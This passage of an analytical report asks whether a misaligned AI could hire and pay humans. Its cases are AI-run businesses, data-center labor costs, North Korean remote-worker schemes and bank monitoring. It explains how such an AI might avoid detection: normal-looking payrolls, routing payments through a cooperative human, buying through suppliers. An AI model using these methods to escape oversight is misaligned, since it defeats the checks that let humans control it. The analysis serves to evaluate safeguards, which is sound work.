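Mona's best-known mistakes involved ordering supplies. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the surplus orders on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window, Mona placed new orders without taking it into account.

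Luna had forgotten its handbook in much the same way. Forgetting is a particular problem for an employer that wants people to stay. The East India Company's soldiers served partly for a pension decades away, and they could rely on written rules and officials who would apply them. Luna also had written rules, but somebody had to tell it to look them up.

### A new boss in the same job

By June, Andon Labs had switched Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the café. Grzelczak noticed that the earlier Mona was flexible, did not always answer promptly and was not pushy. The new one checked the stock down to the box, though it had not ordered any cinnamon buns when Nextgov/FCW's columnist visited. It also asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anybody had tried to sell them some.

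Employees usually hear beforehand when a human manager is being replaced, and they can ask around about the new one. But Grzelczak's boss kept its name and its voice on the wall telephone while its temperament changed. This is a problem for the reply, because someone who accepts a long job from an AI is trusting it to behave next year as it does now. The owner can replace the model at any time, as Andon Labs did here, and an AI without an owner might upgrade itself.

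The new model didn't fix the café's finances. By early May, Mona had taken in about $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of a budget that the Associated Press put at $21,000. In June, the screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor left of the original 300,000 (about $28,000). The two reports give different starting budgets, but both describe a café almost out of money.

Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found in November that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café's revenue. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) explains part of the decline. Over the summer, Mona stopped ordering fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. The only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper. Rubel Ali, one of the two baristas, said that office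 workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and walked out.

Ali had worked there since April and could see the problem from behind the counter. In June, Grzelczak had persuaded Mona to stop making sandwiches in advance because they went bad before anyone bought them. Staff could sometimes change Mona's decisions, so it is odd that nobody managed to get the pastries back.

### What the workers thought

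Grzelczak was enthusiastic in the café's early days. In Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, he calls Mona a surprisingly good boss and says he is free to give his opinions and add things to the menu. He also says the café is much nicer than others he has worked in. He built a "wall of shame" where customers could see Mona's pointless purchases, including nine liters of canned coconut milk, and few baristas would dare to do that to a human manager.

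One of Luna's part-time employees told Pirate Wires that working for Luna was "the easiest job I've ever had," partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity." The other employee's dismissal did not worry him, since he had found that person unreliable and strange to work with. He was more bothered that Luna couldn't make the shop profitable.

Other people dislike the idea of AI managers. Moneywise includes the reaction "It feels dystopian," and a researcher who visited the café hoped that meeting Mona would make people think about the risks. The employee whom Luna dismissed might have a different view from the colleague who stayed, but nobody seems to have published the dismissed employee's account.

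These comments support the reply's claim that some people will work for an AI month after month without feeling degraded. But the workers mostly praise the AI for leaving them alone. That makes the job pleasant, but it also allowed an employee to be late 17 times. Complaints about Mona grew as it began to check on people more closely. An AI that needed careful work from its technicians would have to supervise them more than Luna did, and might be less popular as a result.

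The workers are also unusual. They chose a job that they knew, or soon learned, was an experiment. Reporters from several countries asked them about it, which would not happen to someone who cleaned filters at an AI's power plant.

### Who stands behind the wages

Andon Labs is the employer of record at the shop and guarantees the workers' pay and legal protection. The company wrote in its launch post, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

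Because of this guarantee, someone deciding whether to accept Luna's offer only had to judge whether Andon Labs would pay them, not whether an AI would keep its promises. They could sue the company if it didn't pay.

Suppose that a clerk would accept $20 an hour from an employer who is certain to pay. If he thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that an AI with no company behind it will pay him, it has to promise

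$$\frac{20}{0.8} = 25$$

dollars an hour to make the offer equally good on average. Someone with rent due at the end of the month would want more than that, because the average doesn't help him in a month when no pay arrives.

The café's finances suggest that such doubts would be reasonable. On the day of the June visit, it had lost 715 kronor before lunch. If it had lost only that much each day, its remaining 18,486 kronor would have lasted 26 days, yet it was still open in November. Unless trade improved greatly over the summer and then collapsed, somebody must have put in more money, presumably Andon Labs. Without that money, the baristas would probably have been out of work by July, and Mona might have owed them their last wages.

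The guarantee could also change how people behave at work. Felix can ignore a foolish instruction because Luna cannot dock his pay. If Luna controlled his wages and nobody reviewed its decisions, he might obey more often, even when Luna was wrong, or he might quit. Without human review, the dismissed employee might have kept the job even longer, since Andon Labs, not Luna, raised the matter.

Luna's painters and decorators are the closest thing to a test without the guarantee. They had no employment contract with Andon Labs and dealt with Luna by phone, and they did the work and got paid. But the money came from a company card, and decorating jobs are short enough that the workers didn't have to rely on Luna still existing months later.

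An AI might still have a guarantee, though, because it only needs a company willing to sign the contracts, as Andon Labs was twice. In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering its software to others under the name Pion, with a waiting list. Pion lets people hand a business over to agents that have email, a phone, a web browser and access to banking. Each customer's company would presumably be the employer of record for anyone the agents hired.

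Those companies will not all be as careful as Andon Labs, which exists to study how AI agents fail and has a reputation to protect. An ordinary owner might approve a dismissal without reading it. Workers would still have good reason to take the job, because they would have legal rights and somebody to sue. The main effect of the owner's inattention would be that nobody was checking the AI. In San Francisco, people at Andon Labs watched the shop closely enough to notice a forgotten handbook, and they would probably have noticed if Luna had begun hiring people for some purpose of its own.

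## What it would cost to pay for the labor behind a data center

Andon Labs guaranteed the wages of a few people. An AI that wanted to keep itself running would need a data center, which takes thousands of people to build, power and supply with chips. The wages of those people for a single site are small compared with what a leading AI company earns.

### A site in Texas

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a convenient example because the companies and the city have published figures for it. OpenAI uses the site, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers by satellite, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the campus's eight buildings draw 824 megawatts for computing and cost $31.2 billion.

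Construction employed the most people. The developer, Crusoe, had over 1,000 workers on site in January 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), and by that September Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 there every day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the average annual wage in American construction and mining at $65,360, so 6,400 workers would earn about $418 million a year. The last buildings opened about 29 months after crews began clearing the land. If all 6,400 had worked the whole time, they would have earned $1.01 billion. This estimate assumes too many workers in the early months, but it also leaves out overtime and benefits.

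Estimates of the Abilene data center's permanent staff range from a guaranteed minimum of 57 to Oracle's figure of nearly 1,700, which includes a nearby expansion. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) puts the number at 400. A data center that Meta is building in Louisiana gives a rough guide to their pay. KPEL, a local radio station, reports that Meta gets a tax break there if it creates permanent jobs paying at least about $93,000. At that wage, 400 people would cost about $37 million a year. Larger sites don't seem to need many more people, since Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* projects about 1,000 permanent jobs at a site six times the size of Abilene's.

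The Abilene campus can draw about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling, from on-site gas turbines and the grid. Running at full power all year, it would use 10.5 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost $526 million.

### The wages inside a price

Buying goods is an indirect way of hiring the people who produce them. OpenAI, for example, helps pay the people who run the Texas grid when it buys electricity, because the price has to cover their wages. Power plant operators earned an average of $95,990 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and their employers collect that money from thousands of customers.

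Somebody who buys an AI chip pays a little toward wages at thousands of companies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, employs more than 90,000 people. At the average reported in TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*, their pay and benefits for 2025 would total about $12.2 billion. TSMC buys machines from ASML, a Dutch company that makes the equipment for printing circuits onto silicon, and ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers.

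It is possible to estimate roughly how much. TSMC spent NT$301.8 billion on pay and benefits in 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC reports big rise in employee compensation in recent years* (2025). The revenue figures in insideHPC's *TSMC Reports December 2025 YoY Revenue Up 20.4%* (2026) imply that it took in about NT$2,894 billion that year, so about a tenth of its revenue went to its own workers. Now suppose that every firm in the chain spends a share $s$ of its revenue on its own workers and a share $m$ on goods from other firms, which do the same. The wages in a dollar of sales are then

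$$s + ms + m^2s + \dots = \frac{s}{1-m}.$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $m = 0.5$, wages make up 20 percent of the price. Half is probably too high for $m$, because ASML's production costs, including its own factory wages, are only 47 percent of its sales. Most of the other 80 percent of the price goes to owners, lenders and governments.

### The yearly bill

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI data center typically costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. At the same share, the hardware at Abilene would be $21.3 billion of the site's cost. The table uses an assumed life of five years for chips and other hardware and twenty years for everything else, and it applies the 20 percent rule to whatever the site buys.

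| Item | Calculation | Cost per year | Wages in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 400 × $93,000 | $37 million | $37 million |
| Construction workers | $1.01 billion ÷ 20 | $51 million | $51 million |
| Electricity | 10.5 million × $50 | $526 million | $105 million |
| Chips and other computing hardware | $21.3 billion ÷ 5 | $4.25 billion | $851 million |
| Cooling, electrical equipment, materials and land | $8.9 billion ÷ 20 | $446 million | $89 million |
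| Total | | About $5.3 billion | About $1.1 billion |

The result depends mostly on the chips. If they lasted only three years, the wages would come to $1.7 billion. If the site cost $47 billion, as the city's development agency says, rather than Epoch AI's figure of $31.2 billion, the wages would come to about $1.6 billion.

The workers at the site are the best placed to damage an AI's machines, but they account for only about 3 percent of the wages. The AI could double their pay, as Ford did in 1914, for another $37 million a year.

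But a buyer has to pay the whole $5.3 billion, including the sellers' profits. To get the labor for $1.1 billion, an AI would have to own the power company, the chipmaker and all of their suppliers.

Anthropic is an example of how much labor a small organization can pay for. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and had committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About $69.8 billion of this is due within a year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. If 20 percent of that ends up as wages, it would cover a year's pay for about 200,000 people at the average American wage, or nearly 40 for each Anthropic employee.

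Buying from companies makes it easier for an AI to pay for people's labor without their knowing, because a single payment to a power company covers everyone who works there. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, so a technician in one of its factories has little chance of learning that a particular customer is an AI. A technician who doesn't know this has no more reason to sabotage that customer's chips than anyone else's. The AI would still have to satisfy the people at TSMC who decide which orders to accept.

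### From ten technicians to the whole chain

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day. The table measures several payrolls against that.

| Whose work | Yearly wages | Time for Anthropic to take in as much |
|---|---|---|
| Ten technicians at $93,000 | $930,000 | 7 minutes |
| The Abilene site, including the wages in what it buys | $1.1 billion | 6 days |
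| TSMC and its suppliers, at 20 percent of TSMC's revenue | About $25 billion | 4 to 5 months |
| 20 million people at $20,000 | $400 billion | Almost 6 years |

The last row is based on Cotra's guess that AI depends on tens of millions of people, and on an assumed low average wage, since many of them work in poorer countries. At the average American wage of $69,770, paying the same people would cost $1.4 trillion a year.

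Most of these people also work for other customers. The miners who supply TSMC help to make chips for phones and cars, and the buyers of those products pay most of the miners' wages. An AI that buys chips in a working economy pays only for its share of their labor. If an AI took over and ruined TSMC's other customers, it might have to support the company and its suppliers by itself, or let them shrink and lose some of the skills it needs.

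Revenue also overstates what a company could spend on extra labor, because most of it goes to existing expenses. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss that quarter. The money also belongs to Anthropic, not its models. At the highest estimate of their value, Truth Terminal's tokens would have paid Abilene's permanent staff for less than two years, or covered the site's full costs for four or five days.

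### How long AI will need people

The payroll will change as robots take over some of the work, but forecasters disagree about how fast. Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years, meaning it could survive and grow with no human work. In a debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

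They disagree mainly about robots. Lee pointed out that a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying. Human hands are also full of touch sensors that engineers can't yet match. Even with a good prototype, he thought building the hundred million or billion cheap, durable robots required would take another 10 to 20 years. He had visited a company that makes sidewalk delivery robots and expected them to be everywhere soon, but six years later they were not.

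Cotra replied that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that the main reason they aren't very useful is that they lack the intelligence to use their bodies well. If that is right, better AI could suddenly make existing robots useful. She also gave some weight to the possibility that a very intelligent AI would skip ordinary robots and invent tiny self-replicating machines.

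They also disagreed about tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and seldom write down. Lee imagined everyone in the chip industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remained, and thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that companies would train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work it out again by trial and error.

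Lee doubted that the profits from automating a chip factory would be so large, because the factory might run no faster without people. TSMC's accounts partly support him, since pay is about a tenth of its revenue and replacing every worker with free robots would save at most that much. But Cotra's argument was mainly about building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and if the bottleneck for new factories is a shortage of trained people, automation could be worth far more than the wages it saves. Lee agreed that new factories would be profitable but wasn't sure that robots would remove the bottleneck.

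Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people carry parts to them, repair them and handle the exceptions. Cotra thinks it plausible that an AI civilization with millions of robots could get by with only thousands of people. At $93,000 each, a thousand people would cost $93 million a year, about half a day of Anthropic's revenue. An AI could pay them ten times as much for about five days' revenue. If Cotra is right, money will soon stop being much of an obstacle, although each remaining worker will be harder to replace. Lee's forecast implies that for decades an AI will need either an enormous payroll or an economy that shares the cost.

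### What money cannot quickly buy

OpenAI and Oracle had plenty of money, but the first building at Abilene still took 16 months from the clearing of the land. The preparations before that took longer. According to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), they began in 2021 with a deal for the city to annex more than 800 acres, followed by years of tax negotiations.

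Permits and grid connections can also delay a project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that at least three of the seven Stargate sites will avoid the long wait for a grid connection by using gas plants on the premises, though this probably raises the cost. The owners still need permission to build those plants. Lordstown, Ohio, where another Stargate site is planned, has banned future data centers.

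Skilled workers are scarce too. The United States has about 757,000 electricians. An AI that offered high wages could draw some of them away from other jobs within weeks, but training new ones takes years. One contractor at Abilene had to bring in workers from 37 states for its projects in West Texas, according to Construction Digest. Experienced chip technicians would be even harder to find.

A buyer in a hurry can sometimes pay extra for computing capacity, but only if the capacity already exists and its owner is willing to sell. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) says cost significantly more than multiyear ones. When OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took over the adjacent site.

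Large sellers also want to know who their customers are. Anthropic's commitments run until 2045, and the sellers are counting on it to stay in business and pay. An unknown company controlled by an AI would probably have to pay in advance and explain why it wanted a gigawatt of computing power.

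## North Korea's remote workers and bank monitoring as a tripwire

An AI that secretly hired people would have to pay them through banks or payment firms, any of which might notice. North Korea's government has done something similar by placing workers in American companies under false identities and paying Americans to help them. The workers were human, but North Korea earned wages and paid people while hiding its involvement, often for years before anyone stopped it.

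### The workers and their American helpers

SecurityWeek reports that roughly 4,000 skilled North Korean technology workers, most of them abroad, bring in between $250 million and $600 million a year through these schemes. That is $62,500 to $150,000 per worker. Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight* gives a newer estimate of $800 million a year. Employers soon fire some of the workers for doing their jobs badly, but others last for years.

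The best-known American helper is Christina Chapman, a former waitress. In March 2020, she got a LinkedIn message asking her to be "the U.S. face" of a company that found jobs for overseas workers. Early the next year, she was living in a trailer without running water or heat. The Wall Street Journal's *North Korea Infiltrates U.S. Remote Jobs* (2025) found no indication that she knew her clients were North Korean. But she did know that some of the work was illegal, and told her clients in writing that she could go to federal prison for it.

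Chapman helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The scheme took in more than $17 million, and some of the wages went directly into her bank accounts. She earned just under $177,000, about 1 percent of the total. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and, as Fortune (2025) reports, ordered her to pay an amount equal to her fees.

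The table combines the figures for Chapman with those for later cases from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026), Help Net Security's *Helping North Korean IT remote workers is becoming a fast track* (2026), and Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026).

| American helpers | Companies deceived | Money the scheme took in | What the helpers made | Outcome |
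|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 in the US | More than $17 million | Just under $177,000 | 102 months in prison |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000, shared with four others | 108 and 92 months |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, in separate cases | Nearly 70 | More than $1.2 million | At least $104,100, the sum they forfeited | 18 months each |
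| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena | About 70 | More than $3 million | Not public | Arrested in 2026, not yet tried |

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states, mostly homes where helpers kept company computers for the workers. Agents seized about 200 computers and 29 financial accounts. The accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars, so most of the money had presumably already left.

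The prosecutions have not ended the schemes. In July 2026 an FBI official said the bureau had just found a North Korean working remotely for a federal agency (Federal News Network, *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency*, 2026). In September agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices. The security firm CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day that month, according to Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*.

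These cases suggest that an AI hiring in secret could find helpers too. Although North Korea is deeply unpopular, it recruited Americans for modest sums. They were often short of money and did not know who they were working for. Greig reports that North Korea now also hires freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to do some of the work for a fraction of the salary.

The FBI warned in October 2026 that some North Korean workers had threatened violence to extort money from companies that discovered them, and had paid Americans to deliver threats in person. An employer that relies on wages while hidden may turn to force once someone discovers it.

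### Who noticed first

An employer gave the FBI its lead in Chapman's case. While reviewing its hiring, the company noticed discrepancies in one remote worker's details and contacted the bureau, an FBI agent says in AARP's *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*. Agents then found that many companies were sending equipment to the same address. They raided the house in October 2023, about three years after Chapman began working with the North Koreans.

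Another company traced a worker to Chapman's house on its own. Frank on Fraud (2025), a blog retelling a Bloomberg story, says the company's monitoring software flagged unusual activity on its network. A company executive said it would have missed the worker if it hadn't been looking for North Koreans. Few companies are probably looking for an AI that secretly employs people.

CrowdStrike worked with the FBI to identify the network in Texas. The Justice Department did not say in its announcements about the Wangs how investigators first learned of them. The Wangs' scheme also ran for about three years, and millions of dollars passed through accounts the two men controlled.

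None of these accounts credits a bank with raising the alarm. This doesn't prove that the banks missed the payments, because banks aren't allowed to tell customers they have reported them, and such reports seldom become public. But if banks did report Chapman or the Wangs early on, the payments continued anyway. Financial records did help later, when prosecutors had to show where the wages went.

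### How a bank monitors payments

Transaction monitoring in the United States usually works like this:

1. The bank builds a profile of the customer. It checks who is opening the account, asks what the business does, and forms an idea of what payments to expect.
2. Software compares each payment with the profile and with patterns that have signaled crime before. It produces an alert when something looks wrong.
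3. An employee reviews the alert. Often there is an innocent explanation, such as a seasonal business hiring extra people in December.
4. If the employee finds no reasonable explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.
5. Investigators can search the reports, which may start a new case or add evidence to an existing one.

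A bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions that add up to $5,000 or more if it suspects that they involve crime or are meant to evade the reporting rules. It must also report transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose, or that the customer would not normally make, if it can find no good explanation. Under a separate rule, the bank must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing seems wrong.

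According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year and 21.5 million reports on cash. The dollar thresholds for filing both kinds of report may rise. MLex reports that, according to FinCEN's director, senior Treasury officials are discussing them. An analysis cited by the GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that doubling both thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65 percent in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21 percent.

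### How useful the reports are

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, has the most detailed figures on alerts. In 2017 the surveyed banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, investigators followed up with the typical bank on 4 percent of its reports. If that rate held for all the reports, about one alert in 625 led an investigator to contact the bank.

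This probably understates how useful the reports are, because an investigator can read one without contacting anybody. The institute also wants lighter rules for its members. FinCEN, which has the opposite interest, says that 91 percent of the users it surveyed found the reports valuable, but admits that a low response rate may have made the survey less useful.

The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) has better evidence. In 88.6 percent of the criminal investigations that the tax agency opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect appeared in at least one report from a bank or other business, but only 11.7 percent of the investigations began with such a report. The IRS therefore uses the reports mainly to look up people it already suspects, and less often as a tripwire.

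The GAO found that in 2023 law enforcement agencies looked at less than 3 percent of the cash reports filed over the previous ten years. The GAO had earlier criticized the Justice Department's statistics on bank reports for omitting two agencies that track how they use the reports, so the system's overall usefulness is hard to measure.

The burden on banks is also disputed. FinCEN estimated that a suspicious activity report takes a bank about two hours, while the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) puts it at more than 21. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticizes the system, cites an estimate that American institutions spend $59 billion a year complying. Banks are starting to use AI to write reports, and Thomson Reuters expects this to produce many more reports of uneven quality. That could make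 it harder for investigators to spot the few that matter.

### Why an honest payroll raises no alarm

Suppose a misaligned AI directs a small company with a cooperative owner and pays ten technicians $93,000 a year each. The company pays out $77,500 a month. This is far above $5,000, but that threshold applies only to transactions the bank has reason to suspect, and these payments go to the same people every month, in about the same amounts, for an obvious purpose. The rule on cash does not apply either, because no cash changes hands.

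Banks examine payrolls to find employers who cheat. Financial institutions reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity linked to payroll tax fraud in 2025, according to Perkins Coie. In June 2026 FinCEN advised banks how to recognize companies that hire people without permission to work. One warning sign, according to Debevoise's *Advisory on Financial Crime Risks Posed by “Non-Work Authorized Populations”* (2026), is a company that pays much less payroll tax than a workforce of its size should require. An AI's company that paid its taxes would not show this sign.

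The North Korean schemes were illegal from the start, because they used stolen identities and because American sanctions bar nearly all business with North Korea. An investigator who looked closely enough would find a crime. But an AI that hires willing people through a real company and pays them properly may commit no crime until it uses their work for something harmful.

A bank would have a better chance of noticing where the money came from. Victims of theft complain, and a company that pays wages for months without selling anything looks odd, although many start-ups do the same. Monitoring is therefore more likely to catch an AI that steals its money than one that earns it or gets it from an owner. Monitoring would be even less effective if the AI bought goods and services from ordinary suppliers, because suppliers pay most of the wages that go into a data center.

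### Denton's proposal

Since a bank cannot easily tell when an AI is behind a payment, one option is to require AI agents to identify themselves. Peter Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, suggests five possible rules:

- Owners would have to register any wallet that an AI agent controls.
- Payment firms would manage more tightly the connections that let software send them instructions.
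- Regulators could limit what an agent's wallet may pay for, or how much it may spend.
- Payment firms would flag unusual activity by an agent and pass it to somebody for review.
- The authorities would have the power, set up in advance, to cut off agents in dangerous situations.

Denton's case depends on how concentrated the payment system is. Most money passes through a small number of banks, card networks and exchanges, which can see and block payments, and governments already use them to enforce sanctions. Denton argues that an AI without access to the financial system could not act on a meaningful scale in today's economy, so withdrawing access could work as an off switch. Regulators could relax the rules if fears about AI agents turn out to be exaggerated, whereas a decision not to train a model or build a chip factory is harder to reverse.

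Spending caps would do the most to limit an AI's payroll. An agent limited to $1,000 a day could spend $365,000 a year, which is not enough to pay four technicians $93,000 each. But an agent that does the purchasing for a large manufacturer might need to spend $1,000 in a morning, so its owner would ask for a higher cap. The agents with the most useful jobs would therefore have the most money to misuse.

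Caps also do little to prevent small mistakes. Denton describes an OpenAI agent that bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31 without asking first. Almost any cap would have allowed this. Requiring the owner to confirm each purchase would have prevented it, but would also have made the agent less convenient.

The payments industry is already building ways to recognize AI agents, mostly to make shopping easier. In September 2025, Google announced a protocol in which a customer signs a record of what an agent may buy. In October, Visa announced a scheme that lets online shops check an approved agent's digital signature. These schemes help an honest agent prove what it is, but they do not expose an agent that pays through its owner's ordinary account.

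Registration has the same weakness. A misaligned AI might be registered if it works openly for a company that doesn't know its plans, and the caps and flags would then apply to it. But if it persuades a human to make the payments, the wallet is the human's and the rules for agents don't cover it. The North Koreans relied on Americans in a similar way. Penalties for people who lend their names to an unregistered agent would help, though Americans have continued to help North Korea despite several years of prison sentences.

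### Freezing stablecoins

Denton expects a few firms to become chokepoints even in cryptocurrency, including exchanges and stablecoin issuers. An issuer can freeze its tokens at an address so that even someone with the key cannot move them. In November 2023 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $225 million in tokens that it linked to a criminal group in Southeast Asia.

A freeze could stop an AI's payroll within minutes, even if no human had access to its wallet, and the issuer could easily undo a mistaken freeze. But somebody first has to identify the address and work out that an AI controls it, and a payment to a worker looks the same on the network as any other transfer. Freezing would be most useful after another clue, such as a worker's complaint, had led investigators to the wallet.

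### A hundred accounts among ten million

Suppose that there are 10 million business accounts and that misaligned AIs direct 100 of them. Suppose also that banks have software that flags 90 percent of those 100 accounts and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others. This would be excellent software, but the share of its alerts that were correct would be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}900} = \frac{90}{100{,}089} \approx 0.0009,$$

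or about one in 1,100. There are so many ordinary businesses that even a small error rate produces about 100,000 false alarms. For half of the alerts to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about nine businesses in a million.

The search could still work. The banks in the 2017 survey reviewed 16 million alerts in a year, so another 100,000 would add little to their work. A good reviewer could also remove most of the false alarms. Suppose each review keeps 80 percent of the real cases and only 1 percent of the false ones.

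| Stage | AI-directed accounts still flagged | Other businesses still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09 percent |
| First review | 72 | 1,000 | 7 percent |
| Second review | 58 | 10 | 85 percent |

After two reviews, investigators have a list of 68 accounts, most of them correctly flagged. The reviews also removed 32 of the 90 real cases that the software had flagged, in addition to the ten it missed.

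The calculation works only if the second reviewer learns something that the first did not. Two people who read the same bank statements will tend to make the same mistakes, in which case the second review adds little. If an AI's company pays its staff and taxes like any other, the statements may contain nothing suspicious for either reviewer to find.

The 90 percent figure is also generous. Banks design their alerts around crimes they have seen before, and CrowdStrike knows what to look for in North Korean workers because it has found so many. Nobody has a set of accounts directed by misaligned AIs on which to test how many the software would catch.

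### Signals from outside the bank

The most useful extra information would come from people who see more than the payments. A supplier might wonder why a customer never sends anyone to a meeting, or a worker might notice that the owner cannot explain what the company is for. In Chapman's case, the employer compared different facts about one person. The FBI then compared deliveries across companies, each of which had seen only a single laptop going to a single address.

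American law also lets banks share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. They mentioned such sharing in about 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or little more than 1 percent of the total. Investigators with a suspect in a serious case can ask institutions across the country to search for that person's accounts. FinCEN sent 1,065 of these requests that year and received more than 64,000 matches.

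Information about who owns a company would help too, but the United States is collecting less of it. In August 2026 FinCEN made American companies' exemption from ownership reporting permanent and said it would delete what American owners had already reported, according to the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The change will spare millions of small firms some paperwork, but investigators will have one fewer place to look up the person behind a suspicious payroll.

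### Privacy and people wrongly cut off

If the 99,999 businesses that the software wrongly flagged each employed ten people, and the banks froze their accounts before reviewing them, about a million people might not get paid on time. Denton calls his approach reversible, which is true for an AI agent, but a restaurant that can't pay wages for two weeks may lose its cooks for good. A bank could reduce the harm by delaying only the unusual payments and asking a human at the company to confirm them.

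Software that looked for signs of an AI in charge would probably make more mistakes about some firms than others, especially small firms that lawfully use AI agents for bookkeeping and purchasing. Employers who screen for North Koreans have a related problem because they can easily discriminate against honest applicants. According to Mondaq, the laws against this still apply.

Customers also have little chance to correct errors in a report, because banks are not allowed to tell them it exists. An owner may never learn why investigators are interested in the company. Hundreds of federal, state and local agencies can search the reports, and they ran nearly 64 million searches in fiscal 2025. In February 2026 the Treasury's inspector general found several failings in how FinCEN manages that access, according to Orrick's *Treasury’s OIG reports on FinCEN BSA data management compliance* (2026).

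Some members of Congress think the searches already go too far. In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office, they allege that FinCEN and the FBI have had banks run dragnet searches that sweep up customers who did nothing suspicious. Coin Center, a group that defends cryptocurrency users, says the agencies may have sent banks broad descriptions of the customers they wanted, even though the formal procedure requires them to name suspects. A search for companies that an AI might secretly control would have to begin in much the same way, because there would be no suspect to name yet.

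## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The reply works only if an AI can meet all six conditions together. The table shows how far the employer in each case met them. "Partly shown" means the employer met the condition only for a time, only for simple work, or only with somebody else's help. "Not tested" means the case provides little evidence either way.

| Case | Getting money | Holding it | Finding willing workers | Getting reliable work | Paying without being stopped | Affording enough labor |
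|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica's planters after slavery | Shown | Shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Shown | Partly shown |
| The East India Company's army | Shown | Shown | Shown | Partly shown | Shown | Shown |
| Ford's five-dollar day | Shown | Shown | Shown | Partly shown | Shown | Shown |
| Truth Terminal's donated tokens | Shown | Partly shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
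| AI-run vending machines and online businesses | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Manfred's company | Not tested | Partly shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Errands on RentAHuman | Not tested | Not tested | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not tested |
| Andon Market and Andon Café | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not tested |
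| The cost of the Abilene data center | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly shown |
| North Korea's remote workers and their helpers | Shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not tested |

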